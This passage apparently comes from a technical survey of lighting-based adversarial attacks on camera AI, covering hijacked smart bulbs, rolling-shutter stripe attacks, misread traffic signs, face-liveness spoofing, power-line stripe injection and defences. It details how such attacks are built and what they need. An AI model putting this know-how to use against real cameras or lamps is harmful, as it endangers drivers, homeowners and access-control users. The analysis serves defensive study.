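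*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car's perception system in real driving. But *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found that academic attacks, though fully reliable against certain functions of some commercial systems, succeeded much less often overall than expected. One likely reason is what it calls spatial memorization, in which the system recognises a sign and then keeps it in memory as the car drives on.

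Such a memory could defeat GhostStripe early in the approach. When the sign first came into view, the classifier still read it correctly in about 22% of frames, and a system that stored one of those readings might ignore the later errors. Guo and colleagues, however, assume that newer readings may overwrite older ones. If a system stored a wrong reading, its memory would prolong the attack.

Other sensors also help less with signs than with vehicles. Radar and lidar can detect a parked fire engine regardless of how its lights affect the camera, but they cannot correct a misread speed limit. That correction has to come from another camera or a map. Stripes computed for one camera usually fail on another with a different lens or exposure, so a second camera may read the sign correctly, but some systems give one camera priority. A map may not include a temporary sign at roadworks.

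## What limits these attacks outside the laboratory

Guo and colleagues needed 30 LED units and a roadside rangefinder to mislead a camera about one stop sign. An attacker who takes over a lamp already in the room doesn't have to carry equipment, but is limited by the lamp's position, power and speed. In both cases, the camera may correct for the added light, and most of the attacks depend on information that a stranger would struggle to collect.

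### Taking over a lamp

Researchers have taken control of household lamps many times, sometimes from outside the building. In *IoT Goes Nuclear*, Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues attacked Philips Hue bulbs, which receive commands over Zigbee, a low-power radio standard. A Hue bulb should ignore a request to leave its network unless the sender is within a few centimetres, but a bug in the distance check removed that protection. The researchers made lamps flicker from a moving car more than 70 metres away, and began to affect lamps in an office building from a drone 350 metres away.

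They also worked out the secret key that Philips used to protect new firmware. All bulbs of the same type shared the key, so the researchers could load firmware of their own, and an infected bulb could in principle infect its neighbours. Such a worm would spread through a whole city only if the lamps were dense enough. For a city of area $A$ and lamps that can infect each other over a distance $D$, the critical number is

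$$N = \frac{1.128\,A}{\pi (D/2)^2}$$

For Paris, with an area of 105 square kilometres and an assumed range of 100 metres, this gives about 15,000 lamps. Philips engineers told the researchers that the range in a dense city can be less than 30 metres, which would raise the number to almost 170,000 or more. The researchers only calculated how the worm would spread. Their test firmware changed only the bulb's version label, and Philips has fixed the takeover flaw. An attack on one camera needs no worm, but the work is still relevant to such an attack because it showed that outsiders could get a commercial bulb to accept altered firmware.

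Bulbs that connect straight to Wi-Fi can be much easier to control. In the University of Texas at San Antonio study *Light Ears*, Maiti and Jadliwala (2018) found that LIFX bulbs obeyed any program on the same local network, whereas Hue bulbs sit behind a hub that checks permissions. In a university release that Power Systems Design carried as *UTSA Study Warns of Security Gaps in Smart Light Bulbs* (2019), Jadliwala advised consumers to buy bulbs with a hub.

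A hub helps limit these attacks only if it is secure itself. *Flicker and Fall* (2026) describes bugs, found for the hacking contest Pwn2Own, that gave full control of the Hue Bridge, the hub for Hue bulbs. A flaw in how the Bridge handled certain Zigbee messages let an attacker run code on it, according to an advisory from the disclosure programme Zero Day Initiative (2026). *VA-26-225-01* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that a related product, the Hue Bridge Pro, let anyone on its network control the lights without logging in. The manufacturer has fixed the flaws in both advisories.

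The flaw described in CERT Polska's *CVE-2025-10910* (2025) let a remote attacker with no access to the home network attach someone else's Govee H6056 lamp to their own account and gain full control of it. Govee changed its servers and updated most of the lamps automatically, but two hardware versions cannot take the new firmware, and it is unclear from the advisory whether the server changes fully protect them. Bonaventura and Esposito (2024), in *The IoT Breaches your Household Again*, found vulnerabilities in three models of TP-Link Tapo bulb. *From Temporary Access to Persistent Surveillance* (2026) reports seven flaws in Matter, a shared standard for smart-home devices, and its reference software. These flaws could let someone with brief physical access to a home, such as a visitor, hide a device in the network and keep control of everything on it.

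An attacker could therefore realistically control a lamp in some homes. But an attacker who has reached the home network may be able to take over the camera as well. Cybernews' *TP-Link Tapo camera flaw lets hackers seize full control* describes how someone on the same network could take full control of two Tapo camera models, for which TP-Link has since issued updates. Check Point Research's *Don't be silly it's only a lightbulb* describes a route from a hijacked Hue bulb through the hub into the home network. Misleading the camera with light makes most sense when the lamp is easier to reach than the camera, for example because only the lamp has an unpatched flaw or because the attacker brings the lamp.

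### Whether ordinary commands are fast enough

A steady tint or brightness takes a single command, so any colour bulb is fast enough for the slowest attacks. Switching a light a few times during a robot's journey is just as easy.

Most ordinary lamp controls are too slow for frame-by-frame flicker. About a decade ago, Ronen and Shamir, in *Extended Functionality Attacks on IoT Devices*, tested a Philips system and a cheap one called LimitlessLED. Both had a recommended limit of 10 commands a second, so a lamp could switch back and forth between two states at most five times a second. Later measurements found similar or lower speeds. In 2018, Maiti and Jadliwala counted about 10 commands a second from apps that make a bulb follow music and about one a second from apps that follow a film. The bulb that Noever measured in 2026 took half a second to finish a colour change.

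The video network in the Pony experiment reads 90 frames in 3.6 seconds. At 10 commands a second, the attacker can send only 36 colours in that time. With three numbers per colour, that gives the attacker 108 numbers to choose, compared with 270 if every frame had its own colour. If each colour change takes half a second to complete, only about seven changes fit. The colour must then drift slowly, and the Pony experiment gives no success rate for patterns that smooth.

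Ordinary commands change a bulb's brightness too slowly to create stripes within a single picture. The mug attack set a new brightness about 8,300 times a second, more than 800 times the recommended command rate. The rapid switching that dims an LED bulb is much faster than ordinary commands. Ronen and Shamir measured about 3,000 cycles a second in the cheaper LimitlessLED bulb and 20,000 in the Philips one. At the shortest exposure in the mug experiment, a row collects light for 500 microseconds. The Philips bulb completes ten cycles in that time, enough to give each band its own average brightness. The LimitlessLED bulb completes one and a half, so its dimming would add unwanted stripes.

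The Philips bulb might therefore be able to produce a computed stripe pattern if its firmware were replaced, but this model gives only white light, so it could not colour the stripes. Ronen and Shamir also made both bulbs flicker faster than the recommended rate without changing the firmware, by using features that the makers had not documented or intended. Their receiver detected the signal from more than 100 metres away. The signal carried only several bits a second, whereas the mug attack sets about 257 brightness values for each colour every 31 milliseconds.

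Speed is a much bigger problem than precision. Maiti and Jadliwala used a LIFX bulb with additional infrared LEDs. A program can set the LEDs' power to any of 65,536 levels, but they took about 0.45 seconds to reach full power. One setting every half second would carry 32 bits a second if a receiver could tell all the levels apart, but in practice it could not. With 2,048 levels, 13.8% of the bits arrived wrong at 5 metres and 49.6% at 50 metres, which is about what guessing would give.

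In the same study, a bulb changed colour to match the film someone was watching, and a sensor outside recorded the light through a telescope. After six minutes, a program compared the colours with those of 500 films and ranked the right one 1.19 on average, where 1 is perfect. A bulb can evidently reproduce a planned sequence of colours well enough for a program to recognise it, but this sequence changed only about once a second.

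The infrared LEDs could also allow an attack that people could not see. LIFX includes them to light scenes for security cameras at night, so those cameras are meant to record infrared. The LEDs are too slow for frame-by-frame patterns, so an attacker would have to mislead the model with a steady change in the light. Pony and Cao both used visible light in their bulb experiments, so their results are weak evidence of whether this would work.

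### A budget for the light

The simulation by Sayles and colleagues, in which the LEDs supplied about three times as much light as the room, is a convenient starting point for a rough light budget. The ratio comes from the average pixel values of 85 and 160, with a power of 2.2 to undo the camera's brightness curve:

$$\left(\tfrac{85}{255}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.089, \qquad \left(\tfrac{160}{255}\right)^{2.2} \approx 0.359, \qquad \frac{0.359-0.089}{0.089} \approx 3.0$$

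Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so at twice the distance the same LEDs would supply only three quarters as much light as the room's own lighting. The table continues the calculation, assuming the camera's settings stay the same. The last column gives the largest possible swing in total light, as a percentage above and below its midpoint.

| Distance, compared with the original | LED light divided by ambient light | Average pixel value, LEDs off | Average pixel value, LEDs fully on | Largest swing in light |
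|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 85 | 160 | 60% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 85 | 110 | 27% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 85 | 97 | 14% |
| 4 | 0.19 | 85 | 92 | 9% |

Doubling the lamp's distance from the object cuts the attacker's range from 75 pixel levels to 25, and restoring that range takes four times as much light. Light from a large ceiling panel, or light that reaches the object mostly by reflecting off the walls, would weaken more slowly with distance.

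The same arithmetic applies to the LIFX household bulb in *Light Ears*, which gives at most 1,100 lumens. If it shone equally in all directions, a surface at distance $d$ in metres would receive $1100/(4\pi d^2)$ lux, or 88 lux at one metre and 22 at two. Cowling's robot workspace had 519 lux in normal light and 45 when dimmed. To supply three times the ambient light, the bulb would have to be within about 24 centimetres of the object in normal light and 80 in dim light. In direct sun of 100,000 lux, it would have to be less than 2 centimetres away. Real bulbs send more light in some directions than others, and pale walls reflect some of it, so these distances could easily be off by a factor of two in a small room.

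An attacker who hijacks a room's main light after dark can produce enough light much more easily, because there is hardly any ambient light to compete with. But a camera in a dim room usually exposes for longer, which blurs stripes. A hijacked ceiling lamp is therefore better suited to slow changes and frame-by-frame flicker than to stripes.

### What the camera corrects

Automatic exposure can cancel an even change in brightness almost completely. Suppose the lamp raises the total light $a+\ell$ in the equation $B = g\,t\,r\,(a+\ell)$ fourfold everywhere. A camera that keeps average brightness constant then reduces $g\,t$ to a quarter, which returns $B$ to its old value at every point. White balance adjusts red, green and blue separately in a similar way, so ideal correction would also remove an even tint.

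When Cowling dimmed the room, his front camera adjusted for almost all of the change. Such adjustment would likely weaken Li and colleagues' static attack on household robots, which changes only the brightness of the whole scene. Sudden changes in lighting might work better, because a camera needs time to adjust.

Corrections for colour are less reliable. Cao and colleagues tinted printed faces with a lamp, and most of the prints still passed one live-face check on an iPhone. Uneven light is even harder to correct, because one exposure setting applies to the whole picture. If a spotlight supplies three quarters of the light on one object and none on the next, shortening the exposure darkens both and leaves their ratio unchanged. This may be why Watanabe and colleagues' attack, which aimed a coloured spotlight at a robot's workspace, worked despite automatic correction of both exposure and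 colour.

With frame-by-frame flicker, a camera's automatic settings may adjust to slow changes in the light but not to quick ones. A slow bulb, however, can produce little except slow changes. The attacker would therefore have to test the pattern on the same type of camera with its automatic settings switched on.

### What the attacker has to know

Sayles and colleagues suggest that an attacker could buy the same camera model or look up its specifications. Either would reveal the row timing, but not the exposure in use or which classifier processes the picture. The attack also requires two photographs. Someone who wants to disguise their own face can take them at home, but photographing an object in a stranger's house requires access to the house.

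A black-box attack relies on repeated attempts instead of knowledge of the model, and these take much longer with a lamp than on a computer. If a bulb needs half a second for each new colour, the 24,315 queries in the longest search reported for AdvColor would take almost three and a half hours. The search for a coloured triangle could use up to 10,000 tries on one picture, which would take 83 minutes at the same rate, and each triangle would need a new paper cutout. In practice, an attacker would search on a copy of the model and hope that the result also works on the real system. If the target is a robot, the copy also has to include the house where it operates.

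The other difficulty is that an attacker may not be able to tell whether the attack has worked. A door lock shows whether it has accepted a face, but a security camera normally sends its alerts to the owner. An intruder who relies on the light would find out that it had failed only when somebody responded.

A high success rate per picture can also be too low for a burglar, because one correct recognition may be enough to trigger an alarm. The mug attack produced its chosen label in 84% of pictures. If a camera checked ten pictures and the results were independent, all ten would carry that label only 17% of the time ($0.84^{10} \approx 0.17$). The true figure could be much higher because consecutive pictures resemble each other. An attacker who only wants to avoid the correct label can also accept other errors.

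### Who would notice

People readily see flicker at the speeds that ordinary commands allow. Ronen and Shamir could see even a one-step change on the LimitlessLED bulb, which has 27 brightness settings, but not on the Philips bulb, which has 256. Small, slow changes can therefore escape notice, but the universal pattern in the Pony experiment needed much larger ones.

Ronen and Shamir also made the bulbs flash at frequencies known to trigger seizures, and warn about connected lamps in schools and hospitals.

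According to Sayles and colleagues, one advantage of the attack is that the attacker can return the lamp to steady light at any moment, leaving no evidence on the object. But coloured stripes that nobody saw in the room remain visible in every picture the camera stored, and anyone who reviews the footage could recognise that something was wrong with the light.

### Use outside research

The studies and advisories named so far contain no confirmed case of someone maliciously using light to make an image model err. This is weak evidence that none has occurred, because these sources are not crime records and victims might mistake an attack for a faulty lamp or an unreliable camera. The closest cases are the crashes involving emergency lights, but nobody designed those lights to mislead a camera, and it is uncertain how much they contributed.

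The following statements about real-world misuse concern related attacks on smart lighting, not attacks on camera-based AI. Jadliwala told Communications of the ACM that he knew of no real cases of data theft through smart lights. George Yianni, head of technology for Philips Hue, called the idea "real James Bond stuff" and doubted its practical use. An undated article by the security company Forescout, *Attacks on smart lighting IoT devices*, describes most attacks on smart lights as academic or proof-of-concept, though the company expects criminals to take an interest. CISA's 14 August 2026 assessment of the Hue Bridge Pro flaw lists no known exploitation.

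Criminals take over household devices in large numbers, but for other purposes. Ronen and colleagues cite the attack on the internet company Dyn, in which hackers used default passwords to take control of a huge number of web cameras and flood Dyn with traffic. Ken Munro of the security firm Pen Test Partners told Communications of the ACM that his firm had found 47 million exploitable smart devices, including lights, within three months.

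Ronen and Shamir's classification of attacks on connected devices helps explain the difference. In the simplest kind, the attacker ignores the device's purpose and uses it as one more computer, as happened with the web cameras. The most demanding kind uses the device's normal function to achieve an unrelated effect. Misleading a camera with a lamp is an attack of this kind, and a criminal can make money from a hijacked bulb without attempting it.

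In all the experiments in the table below, the researchers supplied the light themselves or simulated it. None began by taking over someone else's lamp, so no single test has covered the whole attack, from compromising a vulnerable bulb to causing an error in the camera's AI.

| Study | Light source | Physical or simulated | Knowledge and access assumed | Visible to people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
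| Pony and colleagues | Wi-Fi colour bulb | Altered video files, then demonstrations in a room | Inner workings of the model, and a recording of the scene for one version | Yes, in the universal version |
| Sayles and colleagues | Two programmable LEDs | Both | Inner workings of the model, row timing, exposure, ambient light, two photographs of the object | Meant to be invisible, no test with observers reported |
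| Fang and colleagues | 18-watt LED lamp | Physical | Detector results or distances between faces, and control of the lamp at enrolment for impersonation | Meant to be invisible, no test with observers reported |
| Cao and colleagues | Coloured lamp on a printed face | Both | A photograph of the victim, and dozens to thousands of accept-or-reject answers | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | One light for the whole scene | Simulated | Positions of robot and goal, repeatable runs, and a preview of the robot's next action for the switching version | Yes |
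| Watanabe and colleagues | Fixed coloured spotlight | Both | A simulator of the task, then trials on the real robot | Yes |
| Zhao and colleagues | Torch with a coloured sheet and paper cutout | Both | Film of the object, and the model's probability for every label | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | LEDs aimed at a road sign | Both | Camera timing and the car's distance, plus a sensor on the camera's cable for the targeted version | Meant to be invisible, not tested with drivers |

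## Lighting attacks and digital attacks compared

An attacker who edits an image file can set every pixel to any value, while an attacker with a lamp can change only how the scene is lit. This restriction makes some errors harder to cause, but it also shortens the search for an effective attack and makes the result easier to reproduce in a real room.

### How many values the attacker sets

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel, and a digital attacker can choose all of them. The table compares this freedom with that of several lighting attacks, treating every picture as that size.

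| Attack | Values the attacker sets | Image values for each value set |
|---|---|---|
| Digital, one picture | 150,528 | 1 |
| Digital, 90-frame clip | about 13.5 million | 1 |
| Stripes at an exposure of 1/2000 s | 771 | 195 |
| Flicker from frame to frame, 90 frames | 270 | 50,176 |
| Coloured triangle | 9 | 16,725 |
| Coloured light on a printed face | 3 | 50,176 |
| Brightness of a room | 1 | 150,528 |

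The figure of 771 values for stripes overstates the attacker's control. Sayles and colleagues use 257 values for each of the three colours, one for each of the 252 effective rows plus 5 to cover the last row's exposure. But neighbouring rows share some of their light, so only about 180 of the 771 values matter, and fewer at longer exposures.

### A standard digital attack

Projected gradient descent, a common digital attack, starts from the clean picture and repeats one step:

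$$x_{i+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\big(x_i + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i,t))\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the picture after $i$ steps and $J$ is a loss that grows as the model becomes less sure of the correct label $t$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would increase the loss. The computer moves each value a small distance $\eta$ in the direction that increases the loss. The operation $\Pi_\varepsilon$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original.

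Each change is tiny, but they all shift the model's score in the same direction. If the score responds to value $i$ with weight $w_i$, the total shift is about $\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$, a sum with 150,528 terms. On an undefended image classifier, an $\varepsilon$ of a few levels out of 255 is usually enough to make the classifier mislabel nearly every picture. Adversarial training, which includes attacked pictures in the training data, makes a model much more resistant to changes of that size, although some attacks still succeed.

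### What fewer values cost

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) measured how much this attack weakens when it can change only some of the values. They attacked an undefended classifier, ResNet-50, on 10,000 pictures and chose the changeable values at random. The success rate fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the values. Success depended on $\varepsilon d/D$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the changes, $d$ is the number of changeable values and $D$ is the total, so an attacker with half as many values could compensate by making changes twice as large.

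All the lighting attacks in the table are far below a tenth. But each value the attacker controlled in this experiment changed one pixel, whereas each value a lamp controls changes many. Some of those pixels push the model towards the error and others push it away, so their effects partly cancel. If the directions are random, the combined effect of $n$ pixels grows with $\sqrt{n}$, and the attacker needs changes about $\sqrt{n}$ times as large as in a full pixel attack. This factor is about 14 for stripes and 224 for an even tint or frame-by-frame flicker. Godfrey and colleagues found the same square-root relationship when they limited the overall size of the change instead of the change to each value.

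The real penalty can be much smaller than a factor of 224. The flicker patterns that Pony and colleagues computed for single clips shifted the colours by only about 2.5 levels on average and fooled the network on every clip. If the full factor applied, a pixel attack on the same clips would need a shift of about a hundredth of a level, too small for an ordinary image file to store. More likely, the network is unusually sensitive to flicker across the whole frame. Godfrey and colleagues also caution that their rule describes randomly chosen directions and that attacks in particular directions can do better.

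An attacker who controls fewer values can also cause fewer different wrong answers. One who controls only brightness can produce a single series of pictures, from dark to bright, and is limited to the answers the model gives for those pictures. Even with stripes, Sayles and colleagues could make their classifier give only some of its 1,000 labels. Three colour values were enough to deceive a live-face check because it has only two answers, "real" and "fake", and the attacker only has to change one to the other.

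### What fewer values gain

A black-box attacker can search a small set of possibilities quickly. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) applies this idea to digital attacks. It estimates the harmful direction by adding random noise and checking the model's decision, and it needs fewer queries when the noise comes from a smaller set of directions.

Cao and colleagues compared their coloured-light attack with four black-box pixel attacks in a digital test on 200 pictures of fake faces. In every attack, the attacker could see only whether the live-face check accepted a picture. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers let the pixel attacks make changes as large as those made by the coloured light. The coloured-light attack succeeded on every picture after an average of 34 queries, while the pixel attacks that also succeeded on every picture needed between 189 and 1,589.

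The colour search begins by trying 30 random colours, so an average of 34 queries means it often succeeded at or near the first round, before it had many results to guide it. The low number therefore reflects the weakness of the check as much as the quality of the search. It also doesn't show that pixel attacks are weak in general. These methods look for small changes and make poor use of the freedom to make larger ones, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker with white-box access could also use gradients instead of thousands of queries.

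The pixel attacks failed completely when the altered picture also had to survive random changes in view and lighting. The colour search still succeeded, but needed 24,315 queries. It ran for about 20 rounds of 30 colours, testing each colour under 40 random changes. Without this testing, the colours survived random changes only 49% of the time, compared with 47% for the best pixel attack. Having few values to search made it practical to find a robust attack, but did not make the attack robust by itself.

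A tint also leaves the shape of the face intact. Among pictures that had passed the earlier checks, the matcher recognised the victim in at most 47% of those from the pixel attacks and 97% of those from a colour search that also accounted for picture quality.

The same colour can work on many faces. Cao and colleagues noticed that their searches repeatedly produced similar colours, so they tested three of these with a real lamp. The live-face check passed 77% to 95% of photographs when the lamp was at an angle to the print, and 42% to 60% when the camera was at an angle instead.

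Simple light is also easier to reproduce in a real scene, because it has no fine detail for the lamp or camera to lose. But even a simple attack can work poorly outside the computer. The false heartbeat was a slow oscillation in colour, but it succeeded far less often with a real LED than in altered video files.

### Why the usual limit does not suit light

Digital studies limit $\varepsilon$ so that a person cannot see the difference between the clean and attacked pictures. The same limit on light would rule out ordinary lamps, even though a steady lamp is not an attack. The LEDs in the mug experiment, simulated at full power, raised the average pixel value by 75 levels.

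A limit on pixel changes also does not ensure that people in the room will not notice a lighting attack, because it applies to the camera's image, which can differ greatly from the scene they see. Sayles and colleagues hide the flicker by making it too fast for people to see, so only the LEDs, the control chip and the camera restrict their search for a light pattern.

When the light changes slowly enough for people to see, researchers often try to keep it natural-looking. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues replace the numerical limit with a measure of how suspicious the result looks to people, because a very small change may be lost when it is physically produced and recaptured by a camera. The relighting attack on vision-language models used a similar idea, and Zhao and colleagues restricted the size and opacity of their triangle. These limits are looser and harder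 to compare because each research team decides what looks natural. Cao and colleagues don't try to hide the light, because many access-control systems are unattended.

Physical attacks do not always need visible changes, however. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) strictly limited the change to each pixel and tested the results with printed photographs and a driving simulator. Such an attack is hard to compute partly because some of the distortions between file and camera have no usable gradient. The method applies the exact distortion when it calculates the model's output, but ignores it when working backwards to find the next change. This works for a print because a printer can put a different colour at every point. A lamp that lights the whole room cannot control each point separately, so its light has to be stronger.

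### The argument over realism

Papers on physical attacks often argue that digital attacks are unrealistic. Sayles and colleagues point out that someone who can change pixels inside a car or robot already has privileged access and could do more harm by simpler means. They cite researchers who took control of a car's brakes directly. *Phantom Menace* (2025), a study of robots controlled by vision-language-action models, adds that tests with digitally altered inputs may miss weaknesses that appear only when a system senses the real world. Some practitioners in the face-recognition survey argued that companies now protect their data links well enough to make pixel attacks difficult.

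This reasoning holds when the attacker must break into a system to reach the pixels, but many systems accept pictures from anyone. A person who uploads a photograph to a chatbot, marketplace or content filter can edit it first. To mislead a captioning service, an attacker can draw the coloured triangle on the picture without using a torch. For such a service, Zhao and colleagues' digital results describe the real attack, and their physical results hardly matter.

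Digital attacks are also useful for measuring the worst case. If a model gives the right answer for every possible change up to $\varepsilon$, this includes any change within that limit made by a lamp. A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness, because a better attack might succeed.

But this protection covers only changes within the limit, and the changes a lamp makes usually exceed it. Cao and colleagues tested a live-face check with standard adversarial training, using a score that is 1 for perfect separation of real and fake faces and 0.5 for guessing. The check scored 0.72 on ordinary pictures and 0.51 when the test included coloured ones, even though its training data had also included coloured pictures. A digital test can measure the worst case for lighting only if it allows the changes that a lamp can make, as the simulation behind the mug attack did.

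### Why not switch the light off?

An attacker who controls a lamp could turn it off, or shine it into the lens until the picture is white, without needing a model, a search or precise timing. This is a serious objection to the whole method if the attacker only wants the camera to miss something. For example, a sufficiently dark or overexposed picture would also have hidden the faces that the stripes hid from a detector. A robot arm failed under most random spotlights in simulation, so someone who wanted to stop it would have little reason to compute one. Emergency lights also confused vehicle detectors, though nobody designed them as an attack.

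Darkness does not always work as an attack, though. A lamp has little effect in a daylit room, and many security cameras switch to infrared at night. In the simulated house studied by Li and colleagues, turning the controlled light down to zero was not especially harmful to the robot.

The best reply to the objection is that some attackers need a particular error. A thief who holds up a printed face wants the system to accept it, and it won't accept a black or white picture. Cao and colleagues' attack worked best with the print 60 centimetres away, because the lamp caused glare at shorter distances and the photographs were too dark at longer ones. The false heartbeat attack and the targeted version of GhostStripe also need a specific pulse rate or road sign. The mug attack needs a specific label too, although having a mug classified as "perfume" has no obvious use.

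An attacker may also want to avoid an obvious outage. A person or a simple program can notice a black picture, but a plausible wrong answer looks like normal operation. GhostStripe, which is designed to produce a stable misreading, is the clearest example. A patient monitor would probably raise an alarm if it lost the pulse, but might not if it showed a believable false rate. The striped mug is a weaker example because the stripes are visible in the recorded picture.

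Deniability is the weakest argument for using flicker. Flicker that looks like a faulty lamp is easier to explain away than a bright light pointed at the lens, but a lamp that is off is even easier because bulbs often fail.

### The same kind of error through the power supply

An attacker can put stripes in a picture without changing the scene's lighting, so stripes do not prove that anyone tampered with the light. *CamPI* (2026), a paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, describes an attack that produces them by sending an electrical signal into the camera's power supply, while the scene itself looks normal.

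The camera reads its pixels one after another and converts each pixel's voltage into a number. According to Papernotes' *CamPI*, an online summary of the paper, the injected signal disturbs these readings. The signal oscillates too fast for the camera to sample accurately, so the readings form a slower, false wave, an effect called aliasing. The camera fills the picture row by row, so the wave appears as regular stripes.

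The result can resemble the LED stripes, but those follow the sensor's rows because a lamp lights a whole row at once. The electrical signal can change from one pixel to the next, so its stripes can also slant. The signal acts after the sensor has collected the light, so dark surfaces should offer no protection and a long exposure should not blur the pattern. The attack disturbed the pictures from all six cameras tested. Two of them had CCD sensors, an older type that usually exposes all rows together, which suggests that the attack doesn't depend on a rolling shutter.

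*CamPI* reports tests in simulation and with real signals. In simulation, with white-box access, the attack changed the labels that seven image classifiers gave to 96.8% of pictures on average, ranging from 90.6% for the most resistant classifier to 99.8% for the least. The rate was 94.6% on ResNet-101, the type of network that labelled the mug "perfume". These rates don't show that the attack is stronger than the LEDs, which reached 84% with a real camera, because *CamPI* counted any changed label as a success, while Sayles and colleagues counted only changes to the label they had chosen.

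In the same simulation, repeated gradient steps made the attack much more effective, even though the attacker could not set pixels freely. A single step changed the model's answer on 49.8% of pictures, and projected gradient descent, which repeats the step, changed it on 94.1%.

An attacker who can reach a camera's power cable could also unplug it, but a wrong answer can be more useful to the attacker than no picture. The attacker may not need access to that cable. In *PowerRadio*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2025) added stripes to surveillance images through the ground wiring that devices in a building share.

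### What a fair test needs

To show that a computed light pattern matters, a study needs results under unchanged light and under random light of equal strength. The error rate under unchanged light shows how often the model fails without an attack. The increase under random light shows how many errors come from disturbing the light at all, and only the further increase under the computed pattern comes from the attacker's design. The table shows which of these comparisons several studies made.

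| Study | Unchanged light | Random light |
|---|---|---|
| Pony and colleagues, altered clips | Yes | Yes |
| Pony and colleagues, bulb in a room | Yes | Not reported |
| Sayles and colleagues, real LEDs | Yes | Not reported |
| Cao and colleagues, research model with a real lamp | Yes, 7% of prints passed | Not reported |
| Cao and colleagues, two commercial checks | Not reported | Yes, 10.6% and 3.2% passed |
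| Li and colleagues, simulated robots | Yes, but without a repeat to measure chance failures | Yes, but with fewer attempts than the attack |
| Watanabe and colleagues, robot arm | Yes | In simulation only |
| Zhao and colleagues, torch | Yes | Not reported |

Cao and colleagues had too little access to the commercial checks in the table to search for a harmful colour, so they took 500 photographs under randomly chosen colours. The low pass rates are therefore for random colours, and a colour chosen for each product might do better. It is also unclear whether the colour helped at all, because there is no pass rate for the same prints under ordinary light.

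Random light is a fair comparison only if it has the same average power, colours and area as the computed light, and comes from the same lamp. For flicker attacks, a steady lamp of the same average brightness is also a useful comparison, because it separates the effect of the flicker from that of the extra light.

The random condition must also get as many attempts as the search. Suppose a random light setting fools a model 5% of the time and attempts are independent. After 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is $1-0.95^{50}$, or about 92%. A search that succeeds 92% of the time within 50 attempts is therefore no better than random guessing. To avoid this problem, researchers can pick the best setting from each method and test both on new pictures that neither method used in its search.

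## Defences in the bulb, the camera and the model

A defence that blocks every light pattern computed before it existed can still fail against an adaptive attacker, who takes the defence into account when searching for new patterns. Few defences against lighting attacks have been tested this way. The test matters less for defences that rely on the physics of the camera than for those that rely on a trained model.

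### The bulb

A bulb with signed firmware accepts new software only if the software carries the manufacturer's digital signature. The manufacturer signs with a private key, and the bulb checks the signature with a public key, which cannot produce signatures. The Philips bulbs that Ronen and colleagues attacked lacked this protection, because all bulbs of the same type shared one secret key for checking updates. Signatures mainly protect against stripes, which ordinary commands are too slow to produce. An intruder can still turn the light purple with an ordinary command.

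Keeping bulbs on a separate network prevents an infected laptop from sending them commands, but makes them less convenient to use. It would not have stopped the takeover of Govee lamps, because that attack needed no access to the home network.

Limiting how fast a bulb's light can change weakens flicker attacks at the source. Suppose a circuit in the bulb smooths changes with a time constant $\tau$ of 0.2 seconds, so that a colour change takes roughly half a second. The circuit reduces flicker of frequency $f$ to a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+(2\pi f\tau)^2}$ of its original strength. About 2% remains at 33 Hz (near the lowest frequency useful for stripes), 16% at 5 Hz and 62% at 1 Hz. The circuit does not weaken a steady tint. The limit has to be in the circuit because an attacker who replaces the firmware also removes any limit set in software. Owners would lose fast effects such as lights that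 follow music.

None of these measures affects a lamp that the attacker brings along, such as a torch or the LEDs beside a road sign.

### The shutter and the exposure time

A global shutter removes the stripes because it gives every row the same $g(y)$ in the stripe equation. An attacker who knows the camera still can't restore them. But Köhler and colleagues point out that the injected light still reaches the sensor, so their stripe attack becomes simple blinding. A lamp can also still give each frame its own even tint, which is enough for the Pony attack. A global shutter requires extra memory on the sensor or an older CCD design, and replacing cameras already in use costs far more than choosing global-shutter cameras at the start.

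A longer exposure is a cheaper defence. For light that varies smoothly at frequency $f$, the formula for stripe contrast becomes $|\sin(\pi f t_e)|/(\pi f t_e)$, where $t_e$ is the exposure time. The table shows how much contrast remains.

| Change in the light | Exposure 1/2000 s | Exposure 1/250 s | Exposure 1/100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow colour drift, 1 Hz | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Colour alternating between frames at 25 frames a second, 12.5 Hz | 100% | 100% | 97% |
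| Flicker that makes stripes, 450 Hz | 92% | 10% | 7% |
| Flicker that makes finer stripes, 850 Hz | 73% | 9% | 4% |

A long exposure spans several cycles of a fast flicker, so the bright and dark phases average out. It does not remove a slow colour change, because the light hardly changes while the camera takes one picture.

An attacker can adapt to a different exposure by adjusting the lamp, as Fang and colleagues argue, but at long exposures the flicker becomes visible. To make a fully dark band, the lamp must stay off for at least one whole exposure. At the 1/4000 s they used, that is a quarter of a millisecond. At 1/100 s it is 10 milliseconds, and a lamp that alternates between 10 milliseconds off and 10 on flickers at 50 Hz, slowly enough for people to see.

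The measurements support the theory, with one exception. Long exposures defeated the mug attack and stopped GhostStripe from producing the attacker's chosen label, but in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, the classifier still often misread the sign at short distances with an exposure of 1/250 s.

A longer exposure increases motion blur. At 10 metres, each pixel of the camera covers about a quarter of a centimetre. A car crossing the view at 50 km/h moves 5.6 centimetres during an exposure of 1/250 s, which smears it over 22 pixels, compared with 5.6 pixels at 1/1000 s. The longer exposure also collects four times as much light, so in sunshine the camera needs a darker filter or a smaller aperture. Longer exposures are less of a problem indoors. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second moves 1.5 centimetres in 1/100 s, which a camera watching a hallway can probably tolerate.

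### Random timing and special sensors

Randomly varying the exposure would be a weak defence if all the exposures were short. Guo and colleagues prepared signals for four exposures between 1/2000 and 1/750 s and tested each at exposures it was not made for. All four worked over a wide range of exposures and failed only when the exposure was longer than about 1/500 s.

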